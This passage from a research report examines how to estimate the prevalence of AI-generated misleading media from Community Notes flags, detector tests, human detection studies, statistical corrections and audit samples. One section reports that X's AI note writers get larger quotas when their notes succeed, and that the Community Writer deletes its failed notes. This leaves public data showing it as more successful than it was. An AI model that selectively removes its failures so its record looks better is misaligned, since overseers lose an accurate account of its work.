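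A much smaller group may have done something similar in practice. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They wrote notes saying Conservative tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the same tweets. Corrective notes disappeared at a higher rate than usual from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. Indicator could not establish who was behind the five accounts, and found that some of their objections were correct.

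Eighty-four tweets would barely affect a statistic based on all displayed notes, but could seriously distort a study of AI-generated content in one party's campaign. X publishes ratings and status changes, so researchers can look for groups of accounts that vote together and recalculate the results without them. On Meta's platforms, outsiders can see only the notes that passed, so they couldn't tell a successful campaign to suppress notes from an absence of misleading posts.

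## Errors in judging whether content is AI-generated

A user who flags a post as an AI-generated fake is judging both that the post is misleading and that AI made its content. The user can be right about the first and wrong about the second. For example, someone might post a real but old photo of a flooded airport as news, and a note might dismiss it as AI-generated. The post should be counted as misleading, but not as AI-generated.

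Some reporting systems don't separate the question of whether content is AI-generated from the question of whether it is harmful. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' rules, TikTok tells users to report undisclosed AI-generated content under the same heading as general misinformation and harmful deepfakes.

Crowds are fairly good at judging whether a claim is accurate. Fact-checkers agreed with most of the notes they examined from the Community Notes pilot, and Drolsbach and colleagues cite research in which the pooled judgements of ordinary people were about as accurate as those of experts. Crowds may not be as good at judging whether content is AI-generated. People can check an unemployment figure against a published source, but they may have nothing to check an image against, so they have to judge it by its appearance.

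### How well people recognise AI-generated media

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies that found an average accuracy of 55.5% in judging whether content is AI-generated, barely better than guessing. More recent results range from below 50% to 85%, largely because researchers tested different material.

Accuracy combines sensitivity, the share of AI-generated items that a judge catches, and specificity, the share of real items that the judge correctly identifies as real. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, measured both in 973 American adults, who each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half the clips were real, and the rest came from the AI tools Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the AI-generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones.

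How well people recognise AI-generated video depends heavily on how it was made. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real. Participants recognised 79% of the AI-generated clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a text description. If social media users have the same difficulty and creators switch from still images to text descriptions, AI-generated video would appear to become less common.

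Results for still images vary just as much. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people, while *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54% among 165. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images. Kim and Kim used only faces, which people tend to judge better than landscapes. Two thirds of the portraits in their pool were AI-generated, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

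Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, tried to include a realistic mix of easy and hard images in an online quiz. The 12,500 players were right 62% of the time. This figure may be a better guide to how well people judge everyday images, although they played the quiz in August 2024 and generators have improved since.

Accuracy also varies widely between images, which averages don't show. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. But for individual AI-generated images, the share of correct answers ranged from 32% to 99%.

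Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgements of audio recordings from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. They identified only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice services, which are among the easiest for hoaxers to use. Imitations of a particular person are also hard to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

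People choose what to flag, so the accuracy of those who feel sure matters more than the average. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants were right 45% of the time but felt 62% certain. The most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time but felt only slightly more certain (67%). Kim and Kim, however, found that people who were more confident in their ability to spot AI were more accurate, so self-selection may make flags somewhat more accurate. They also found that accuracy among phone users fell by about six percentage points per decade of age, so the quality of flags could change as a platform's users get older.

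People's accuracy in these experiments could be higher or lower than in ordinary browsing. Participants knew that some items were fake and had to give an answer, whereas people scrolling through a feed may never consider whether an item is fake. But a user deciding whether to flag an item can look for the original, read the replies or examine the account that posted it, which most participants couldn't do.

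### Why flag data contain so little AI-written text

Notes identify very little AI-written text. Drolsbach and colleagues found that 12.6% of the AI-generated posts with displayed notes, or about 760, had no attached media. These made up less than 1% of the 82,076 misleading posts in their sample, and at least one of them linked to media hosted elsewhere.

People may use chatbots to write misleading posts more often than flags and fact-checks indicate, because AI-generated text can be hard to recognize. It need not contain a visible error, such as the six-fingered hand in some generated pictures, and a 30-word post gives readers very little evidence for judging whether AI wrote it. In a 2024 study by Frank and colleagues, which Kim and Kim cite, people in several countries often could barely tell AI-generated text from human writing.

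Note writers also have little reason to try to identify AI-written text. To correct a false claim about vaccines, they need a good source on vaccines, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the claim. A researcher who then searches the notes for mentions of AI will classify an AI-written post as non-AI, even if the note is correct. The sensitivity of this process for AI-written text is probably close to zero.

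### Real content that people call AI-generated

WITNESS, an organisation that helps journalists and others verify suspected deepfakes, runs a service that lets them submit doubtful material to experts. According to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), about a third of the cases involve authentic media falsely called AI-generated. In Ghana, for example, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a genuine recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. People submit cases that are already in dispute, so a third is not the error rate for accusations in general.

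In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), politicians who falsely called authentic video a deepfake made people more likely to believe it was one, and this belief improved people's view of the politicians' leadership.

Many false accusations are honest mistakes. Of more than 1,000 images in the quiz by Roca and colleagues, only three fooled more than 80% of players, and all three were real photographs. Players did worst on a picture of US troops in Afghanistan, with odd light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter, which only 12.6% recognised as real. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, listeners did worse than chance, partly because they often mistook human voices for artificial ones.

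People may also have become more suspicious. In the 2021 version of Müller and Choong's game, players caught 72.9% of fakes and correctly judged 72.7% of real recordings to be real. In 2026, players caught almost the same share of fakes but correctly judged only 64.1% of real recordings. Some of the drop may be due to different players and recordings. Still, a change like this could make fakes seem to be getting more common when they aren't. If 10% of recordings were fake in both years, players would have called about 32% of them fake with their 2021 accuracy and 39% with their 2026 accuracy.

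In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants reported which answer they leaned towards when they could not decide whether an image was real or AI-generated. Of those who saw everyday scenes, 70% leaned towards "AI-generated", compared with 89% of those who saw more unusual scenes. Yet the second group took 60% of the AI-generated images for real, presumably because those images raised no doubts.

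Review can remove some false accusations. If one party's supporters call a genuine video of the other party's rally AI-generated, the bridging algorithm should keep their note off the post, because the other side's raters will object. This safeguard doesn't help with a strange but real landscape photo, which neither side has a partisan reason to defend. Even on r/RealOrAI, where members discuss each case at length, they mistook real content for AI more often than the reverse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let users appeal against an AI label on human-made content, so when other platforms mislabel such content, the mistake may never be corrected in their figures.

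### The tools that flaggers use

Someone unsure whether content is AI-generated can use a detector, which is software trained to recognise AI-generated media, or ask a general-purpose chatbot. Detectors can do very well in their developers' own tests. Microsoft's detector was right more than 95% of the time on the kinds of images in the quiz by Roca and colleagues, and the one that Müller and Choong used scored 94.5% on speech.

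*The Synthetic Media Shift* tested six models on images from X and got much lower scores. The researchers took the 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had labelled AI-generated and matched them with an equal number of real photographs posted with misleading captions. Three of the models were specialised detectors (SPAI, RINE and BFree), and three were vision-language models, which can interpret both images and text.

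| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | 52.7% | 72.2% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 78.8% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

All six models became worse at detecting AI-generated images as generators improved. Between early 2023 and late 2025, sensitivity (the share of AI-generated images correctly identified) fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE, from 70.7% to 41.7% for BFree, from 82.2% to 62.2% for Gemma and from 61.1% to 45.7% for Grok. Specificity (the share of real photos correctly identified) changed little.

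Only 91% of this test's "AI-generated" labels on images held up in the researchers' manual check, so even a flawless detector would have had a measured sensitivity of about 91%. Gemma had also helped create the labels, using the note, which may have inflated its score. But neither problem easily explains a fall of 35 percentage points.

Other tests suggest that detection tools perform poorly outside the laboratory. WITNESS (2025) describes poor-quality footage, layered manipulation and unfamiliar languages as common obstacles. In *FakeParts* (2025), which covered partly and fully AI-manipulated videos, 80 people were 75.3% accurate, better than every automated method. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five leading detectors in May 2026. On average they labelled 13.3% of authentic photos AI-generated, and the worst mislabelled 40%, according to PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until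 Proven Innocent*.

Many people also use chatbots to judge whether content is AI-generated. Tuquero, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact about images of the war with Iran, quotes an expert who warns that a chatbot's accuracy depends on how recent its training data are and how the user words the question. Both are problems when people ask about breaking news.

Community Notes often cite chatbots as evidence, sometimes with a link to one of Grok's replies on X. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that 9.5% of notes on AI-generated images and 12.3% of those on AI-generated videos named a specific AI system. Grok was the most common, with 46.8% of these mentions in the image data and 39.4% in the video data. ChatGPT came second for images, at 16%. Some notes probably name a system because it made the fake, which is likely why Sora accounted for 37.2% of mentions in the video data. Grok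 can also generate images, so some of its mentions probably refer to it as the tool that made the fake.

Fairly few notes therefore openly rely on a chatbot, but contributors don't have to say how they reached their verdict, and raters don't give sources at all. Grok may also do better on X than in the test, where it was given only the image, without the post or replies.

### Why more raters don't cancel shared errors

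If raters make independent mistakes, a large group can be far more accurate than its members. For example, if 101 such raters each have a 62% chance of judging an image correctly, the majority will be right about 99% of the time.

Raters' errors are correlated, because the same images fool many of them. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, only 32% of participants recognised one of the AI-generated images as such. If 101 such people voted on that image, the majority would almost always be wrong, and a larger group would make a wrong majority even more likely.

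The problem is worse when raters rely on the same tool. Suppose that 60 of the 101 raters ask the same chatbot about an image, get the same answer and accept it, while the other 41 judge for themselves. The 60 are a majority, so the group's verdict always matches the chatbot's. If the chatbot has Grok's measured sensitivity of 52.3%, the group will miss nearly half of AI-generated images.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation between raters' errors, ρ. For estimating an average, n raters are worth only

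effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between raters (ρ) is 0.2, 100 raters give about as much information as five independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent raters can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

Bridging does not solve this problem. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and the bridging algorithm will treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

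Raters can also copy each other. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a recent MSNBC clip of a large crowd in Boston to 2017. The note never passed review, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on it. A false claim that content is AI-generated could spread in the same way, and a hundred reports based on that claim would repeat one mistake rather than provide independent evidence.

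### Errors in researchers' labels

Researchers add further errors when they sort flagged posts into AI-generated and other. Drolsbach and colleagues gave a model only the notes, so if a note wrongly described a real photo as AI-generated, the model would mislabel the post even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

The coders agreed with the model on 92% of pairs of posts on average, and closely with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each pair contained one post labelled "AI-generated" and one without that label, so a coder who guessed would agree with the model half the time. The 92% therefore doesn't measure the share of "AI-generated" labels that are right.

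Let p be the share of "AI-generated" labels that are correct, and r the share of "not AI-generated" labels that are wrong. If coders always recognise AI-generated posts and guess when both posts in a pair are of the same kind, then

expected agreement = 1/2 + (p − r)/2

Agreement of 92% implies that the share of posts that are AI-generated is 84 percentage points higher among those labelled AI-generated than among the rest. If none of the rest are AI-generated, 84% of the labelled posts are, and the overall AI share falls from 7.3% to 6.2%. If 2% of the rest are AI-generated, 86% of the labelled posts are, and the overall share rises to about 8.2%. Coders also make mistakes, which would lower agreement even if the labels were perfect, so the proportion of correct AI labels may be higher than these estimates.

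The manual check in *The Synthetic Media Shift* also covered the other two categories. The researchers agreed with 95% of the "edited" labels on images and 88% of those on videos. They agreed with 92% of the "miscaptioned" labels on images and 91% of those on videos.

These error rates put rough limits on the AI shares. If 9% of the "AI-generated" image labels are wrong and no AI-generated image is in another category, the AI share for images falls from 16.3% to 14.8%. If every image wrongly labelled "edited" or "miscaptioned" is AI-generated, the share is about 20.8%. For videos, where 13% of the "AI-generated" labels were wrong, the same calculation gives a range of 11.1% to 19.1%, compared with the published 12.8%. The upper limits are unlikely because some of these errors must be edited media labelled as miscaptioned, or the reverse. Most of the uncertainty comes from the miscaptioned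 category, which is so large that even a small error rate affects many posts.

A simple search for mentions of AI would do worse. It would miss about two fifths of the notes on AI-generated images and wrongly include 2.5% of those on miscaptioned images and 2.8% of those on edited ones. It would therefore put the AI share of image notes at about 12% instead of 16.3%, and nearly a fifth of the notes it counted would not be about AI-generated images.

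### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct for it. The share of items that the judge calls AI-generated is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part comes from correct calls and the second from false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

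true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 3% of posts AI-generated, and correctly identifies 80% of AI-generated posts (sensitivity) and 98% of other posts (specificity). The true rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, which is less than half the rate the judge reported.

The uncorrected figure becomes more misleading as AI-generated posts become rarer. If 100 out of 100,000 posts are AI-generated (0.1%), the same judge catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 posts. The observed rate is then 2.1%, about 20 times the true rate, and 96% of the flagged posts are false alarms. If no posts were AI-generated, the judge would still flag 2% of them.

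The correction needs a precise estimate of specificity. In the first example, a specificity of 99% instead of 98% would raise the corrected rate from 1.3% to 2.5%, and a specificity of 97% would lower it to zero. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, a researcher would have to test the judge on roughly 750 items known to be real.

Human judges are much less accurate than the one in this example. If 10% of clips were AI-generated, viewers with the accuracy that Xue and colleagues measured would label 39% as AI-generated. At the same prevalence, GPT-5-mini would label 19% as AI-generated, based on its results on images from X. Its figure is closer to the truth because it mislabels fewer real images, even though it misses nearly half of the fakes. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is only 0.25 for the viewers, so it multiplies any error in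 the observed rate by four. For a judge who does no better than guessing, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible, which is roughly the situation with AI-written text.

### When sensitivity falls with each new generator

The correction also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from the test to the data being measured. New generators break this assumption. Gemma's sensitivity, for example, fell from 82.2% to 62.2%, while it wrongly labelled about 31% of real images as AI-generated throughout. If the true share of AI-generated images rose from 10% to 15% over the same period, Gemma's observed rate would fall from 36.1% to 35.7%. A researcher who still used the early sensitivity would get corrected rates of 10% and then about 9.2%, so a 50% increase would look like a small decline.

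In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated what happens when researchers wrongly assume that a classifier's error rates are constant. In one simulation, the estimate was 98% when the true rate was 33%, because the classifier could barely tell the two kinds of item apart. With a strong classifier, the estimate was 63% when the true rate was about 60%. A better judge therefore makes the estimate less dependent on assumptions that researchers may be unable to check.

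Researchers can measure sensitivity again after each major release, but they need recent images known to be AI-generated. If they use images that Community Notes contributors have caught, as *The Synthetic Media Shift* did, they leave out the fakes that nobody noticed. Detectors probably miss more of those too, which would make the measured sensitivity too high and the corrected rate too low.

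## Delay, and changes in the flagging systems over time

Flagging takes time even when the judge recognises every fake, so a count misses any flags that arrive after it is compiled. Statisticians call this right-censoring. When the data end, content that will be flagged next week looks the same as content that will never be flagged. Counts for recent months therefore look low at first and rise as later flags arrive.

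The R Street Institute downloaded Community Notes data on March 23, 2026. Between 17.5% and 20.2% of each month's AI-written notes from October to February had reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.4% of those from March. The institute says the March figure was lower because many of that month's notes had not yet collected enough ratings.

Older months can lose items too. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, X removes deleted posts and their notes from its public data, so a researcher who downloads data for the same month a year later may get a lower count. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, found that a note made a post's author 80% more likely to delete it. A series built from a single download can therefore undercount both recent and older months.

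### How long notes take

Published delays differ partly because researchers measure them between different events. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. The table shows other intervals.

| Interval | Source | Period | Median (hours) | Mean (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post to first note, AI-generated images | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | January 2021 to January 2026 | 11.7 | – |
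| Post to first note, miscaptioned images | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | January 2021 to January 2026 | 9.4 | – |
| Post to first note, AI-generated videos | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | January 2021 to January 2026 | 11.3 | – |
| Post to first note, miscaptioned videos | *The Synthetic Media Shift* | January 2021 to January 2026 | 9.1 | – |
| Post to first helpful note | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | 15.3 | 65.7 |
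| Note to "helpful" status | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Note to verdict, human writers | R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 6.3 | 21–22 |
| Note to verdict, AI writers | R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 6.0 | 21–22 |
| First question to Grok to first displayed note | Wack and Warren | January to February 2026 | 7.3 | – |

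The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of notes take days.

Papers on Community Notes often repeat that notes take 26 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has received about 80% of its engagement. The 26-hour figure comes from Mohammadi and colleagues, whose data end in January 2025. They don't clearly state the starting point, but they then discuss the delay "between Note creation and Helpful status", and 26 hours is much closer to the 21.7 in the table than to the 65.7. *Needs More Ratings*, from November 2026, also gives 26 hours, but as the time since the post.

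Mohammadi and colleagues credit the 80% figure to the 2024 study by Renault and colleagues, which found an average delay of 15 hours. Quoting 26 hours and 80% together therefore combines results from two studies. Both figures predate AI note writers.

The system appears to have been faster in 2026. According to the R Street Institute, the median time from note to verdict fell from about 7.5 hours in September 2025 to about 5 hours in early 2026. Wack and Warren found that among posts that users asked Grok about and that eventually had a displayed note, 83% had one within a day of the first question. They measured from that question, so the delay from the post itself was longer.

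Even a delay of a few hours is long compared with how quickly posts spread. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came in the first 5.75 hours, by which time only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared.

Some late flags never enter the count. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the longer contributors took to write a note, the less likely it was to reach "helpful" status. *Needs More Ratings* examined about 153,000 notes that had good ratings but too few to appear. Of these, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after three days.

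AI-generated images and videos take about two hours longer to receive a first note, which should make them less likely to be included in a count of displayed notes. For videos, raters agree more readily, and this seems to outweigh the delay.

Delay can also distort exposure-weighted figures, because a note reduces the spread of the post it appears on. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes that appeared within 12 hours prevented an average of 673 reposts, while those that appeared after 47 hours prevented about two. If AI-generated posts get their notes later than other misleading posts, the notes reduce their spread less, which may explain a little of their higher view counts.

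### Correcting for flags still to come

If past data show how quickly flags usually arrive, a researcher can estimate the final count:

estimated final count = count so far / share of flags that normally arrive in that time

Suppose a platform has received 300 flags about last week's posts, and 60% of flags normally arrive by this point. The estimated final total is 300 / 0.6 = 500 flags. Insurers use the same method to estimate claims that customers have yet to file.

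The correction accounts only for late flags. If users would eventually flag 500 of 10,000 harmful posts, it recovers those 500 and leaves out the other 9,500.

If people post at a steady rate and a researcher counts a period's displayed notes on its last day, the share of notes missing from the count is at most the mean delay divided by the length of the period. With a mean delay of 65.7 hours, that limit is about 9% for a 720-hour month and 39% for a week. Using the median delay of 15.3 hours instead would wrongly put the monthly limit at about 2%.

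By the same reasoning, an extra two hours of delay for AI-generated items would lower their monthly count by about 0.3%. Right-censoring therefore has little effect on monthly AI shares based on notes, unless the mean delays differ much more than the medians do. It has a larger effect on daily and weekly figures.

When flags on AI-generated items and flags on other items arrive with different delays, each group needs its own correction. Suppose users will eventually flag 100 AI-generated items and 900 others. If they have flagged half of the first group and 60% of the second so far, the count contains 50 AI-generated items and 540 others, an AI share of 8.5%. Dividing both numbers by 0.6 leaves that share unchanged, while dividing 50 by 0.5 and 540 by 0.6 gives the correct share of 10%.

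The method assumes that flags keep arriving at the same speed. A new generator can slow them down by making fakes harder to recognise. If only 40% of flags now arrive in the time that 60% used to, a week that will end with 500 flags has 200 so far. Dividing by the old 60% gives an estimate of 333, so the number of fakes seems to have fallen by a third. Faster flagging has the opposite effect. If 80% arrive in that time, the count so far is 400 and the estimate is 667.

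Researchers can check the assumption by saving successive downloads and comparing how quickly the data for recent weeks become complete. They can also wait until those data are more complete before using them. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues downloaded their data on July 1, 2025, but analyzed delays only in notes written by the end of May, because X locks a note's status after two weeks.

EDMO avoids most right-censoring by counting fact-checks in the month they come out, but this makes its figures lag behind what people post. During the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared, according to research cited in *Needs More Ratings*. With a delay like that, EDMO would count many fakes from the end of October in its November figures.

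### AI programs as note writers

X began letting AI programs propose notes in July 2025 and admitted the first program on September 2, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All of them work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X.

AI programs wrote 7.4% of the 423,915 notes in the R Street Institute data overall, but their use grew rapidly. They wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, and their share of all proposed notes rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March.

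AI programs' share of displayed notes grew faster still. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review put it at between 5% and 10% a day. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, reported a seven-day average of about 22.9% in February, when they launched Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. Mantzarlis expected the share to reach 50% by December, but it did so in May, when eight AI programs wrote 50.3% of displayed notes over three weeks, according to Indicator.

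Miller and colleagues report that X's own Community Writer, a program that runs several accounts, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system, although Indicator had described the AI writers in May as belonging to a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

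The Community Writer draws posts from feeds based on users' note requests and questions to Grok. The largest feed held 682,889 posts over four weeks and accounted for 8.1% of all views on X. A model that predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note passed 17% of that feed. Two language models then research the posts and draft notes, and other models reject the weaker drafts. Once a submitted note has at least three ratings, another model can delete it if it seems unlikely to succeed.

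AI writers have extended the coverage of Community Notes. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human. If people would not have written notes on any of these posts, AI writers increased the number of posts with displayed notes by about 72% (100 / 58). The real increase is probably smaller, because some people must have decided not to write a note after seeing a good AI-written one.

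The new coverage is selective, though, because X gives AI writers larger quotas when more of their notes succeed. A success rate of 10%, after subtracting notes rated unhelpful, allows 50 notes a day, while 20% allows 500. This rewards AI writers for choosing posts that raters can agree on, which probably favours AI-generated videos over political claims.

In the R Street Institute data, AI writers also ticked "manipulated media" more often, on 39.4% of their notes compared with 13.3% for human writers. This may be partly because about 18% of human notes defend the post, which AI writers cannot do. That category also covers conventional editing.

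This difference can create a trend even if what people post does not change. If both groups keep ticking the box at these rates, the share of notes with a tick rises from 13.4% when AI programs write 0.2% of notes to 16.6% when they write 12.7%, and to 24.0% when they write 41%. The share would nearly double between September 2025 and June 2026. The 24.0% figure assumes that the Community Writer ticks the box as often as earlier AI writers did.

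AI note writers have a mixed effect on speed. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer had the first surviving note 60% of the time. But DiResta, who built an AI note writer for election rumours, found that many government websites block automated access, so her program often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. AI writers may therefore speed up notes about familiar hoaxes more than notes about breaking news.

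Proposed notes have also become harder to compare over time. The Community Writer deletes many of its failed notes, which then disappear from X's public data. The remaining data understate how many posts the program flagged and make its notes look more successful than they were.

The number of ratings has grown much more slowly than the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Total ratings rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03). If AI-written notes draw raters away from human-written ones, some human-written notes that would previously have appeared will no longer appear.

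### Other breaks in the series

AI writers are one of several changes that make older and newer Community Notes figures hard to compare:

| Date | Change at X | Likely effect on counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | X starts to lock a note's status after two weeks | Later ratings no longer change old counts |
| May and September 2023 | X rolls out notes on images, then on videos | More notes about media |
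| July 2024 | Ordinary users can request notes | More notes on posts that many users question |
| September 2025 | X admits the first AI writer | More notes, with more about manipulated media |
| November 10, 2025 | X adds a second scoring model | Some notes appear with fewer ratings |
| February 2026 | X announces that people can refine AI-written notes | Human and AI notes become harder to separate |

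The mix of people who write notes has also changed. In 2025 the number of authors active each month fell by 8.4% overall, while the number writing in Japanese grew by 8%, according to Indicator. A study that searches notes for English keywords would miss part of that shift. Data series based on fact-checks also have breaks, such as when Meta ended its US programme in April 2025.

A published chart should at least mark these dates. Researchers can also recalculate the series under constant rules, because X publishes its scoring code and ratings. They could apply an old version of the algorithm to new ratings, or leave out AI writers, whose accounts X identifies in its data. Neither method fully restores the old system, because human contributors now choose posts knowing that an AI may already have written a note.

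### What drove the rise after Sora 2

Sora 2 came out on September 30, 2025, four weeks after X admitted its first AI note writer and six weeks before it introduced the second scoring model. The number of notes on AI-generated videos in CONVEX jumped after Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out. The jump could therefore reflect more AI-generated videos, more attention to them, or more capacity to write and approve notes.

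AI writers probably explain little of it. CONVEX ends in January 2026, when their share of proposed notes was still small. Even at the 12.7% share they reached in March, there would be about 14.5 AI-written notes for every 100 human ones. At the rates above, about 5.7 of those 14.5 would have the "manipulated media" tick, compared with 13.3 of the 100 human notes. AI writers would therefore have increased the number of notes with that tick by at most 43%, and by much less in October. At the 41% share that the Community Writer reached in June, the number would roughly triple.

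*The Synthetic Media Shift* found that the number of notes on AI-generated media rose while the number on edited media stayed relatively stable. A general increase in the capacity to produce notes should have raised both, so the difference points to a cause specific to AI.

It is harder to separate an increase in content from an increase in attention. News about Sora 2 may have led people to examine videos they would previously have ignored. Some notes name Sora, which shows that its videos reached X, but those videos may have replaced fakes that people would otherwise have made with another tool.

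The three explanations predict different changes in other data:

| Evidence | More AI-generated videos | More attention to AI | More capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written notes on AI-generated videos | Rise | Rise | Little change |
| Notes wrongly calling real videos AI-generated | Little change | Rise | Could rise |
| Views before the first note | Little change | Fall | Fall |
| Notes on other misleading posts | Little change | Little change | Rise |

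Views before the first note would be especially useful for telling whether users had become more alert, because more alert users should catch the same kind of video after fewer people had seen it. A new generator could hide this effect by making videos harder to recognise, so researchers would need to compare videos of similar quality. X's public notes data don't record a post's views when someone writes a note, but researchers could collect view counts by checking a fixed set of new posts every hour.

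OpenAI's closure of the Sora app in spring 2026 allows another test. Researchers could extend CONVEX past January and compare human-written notes on AI-generated and miscaptioned videos before and after the closure. A fall only in notes on AI-generated videos would suggest that the supply of these videos had driven much of the earlier rise. The World Cup complicates the comparison from June onwards because it may have increased both the supply of fakes and the attention to them.

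Up to January 2026, a real increase in AI-generated videos is the most likely main cause of the rise in notes, because the number of notes on edited media was stable and AI writers' share was small. The size of that increase remains uncertain. From spring 2026, the same chart would be much weaker evidence of what people post, because AI writers alone could cause a large rise in notes.

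## How audit samples estimate prevalence

An audit sample, drawn at random from a defined pool of posts or views, can measure harmful content that nobody has flagged. This avoids most of the distortions in flag counts. But auditors need access to the pool, and the sample has to be very large if harmful content is rare.

### From a pool to an interval

Suppose a platform wants to know what share of yesterday's views in France showed misleading content. The platform draws 2,000 views at random from its log of those views, and reviewers judge that 60 of them showed misleading content. The estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.7%.

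The platform must know each view's chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. If it samples views from groups at five times the rate of views from the main feed, it gives each view from a group a fifth of the weight.

A sample can't be weighted to estimate prevalence unless the probability of selecting each item is known. The company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 59% of the videos in its For You feed as "AI slop", according to *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026). That figure may fairly represent what a new user sees, but it can't be converted into an estimate for TikTok as a whole, because nobody knows what chance any other TikTok view had of being included in the test.

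The interval in the French example accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes or content missing from the pool, and a larger sample wouldn't correct either problem.

### The cost of rarity

If p is the prevalence and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of p, a simple random sample needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

views for a 95% interval. At a prevalence of 0.05%, an interval of ±20% of the estimate (0.04% to 0.06%) takes about 192,000 views. At 30 seconds a view, judging them would take 1,600 hours, and only about 96 of the views would be violations.

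| Prevalence | Views needed for ±20% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 288 |
| 1% | 9,500 |
| 0.05% | 192,000 |
| 0.005% | 1.9 million |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many views.

The share of violations that are AI-generated is even harder to estimate. If ten of the 96 violations were AI-generated, the estimated share would be about 10%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 18%. An audit of 192,000 views would be too small to show whether the share had risen from 8% to 12%.

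When reviewers find no violations, the upper 95% limit on prevalence is about 3 divided by the number of views they sampled. A sample of 7,500 views without a violation would therefore support a limit of 0.04%, the figure Meta uses in its example of an upper limit for terrorist propaganda. With that limit, the true prevalence could be 0.03% or almost zero.

### Pinterest's method: oversample and reweight

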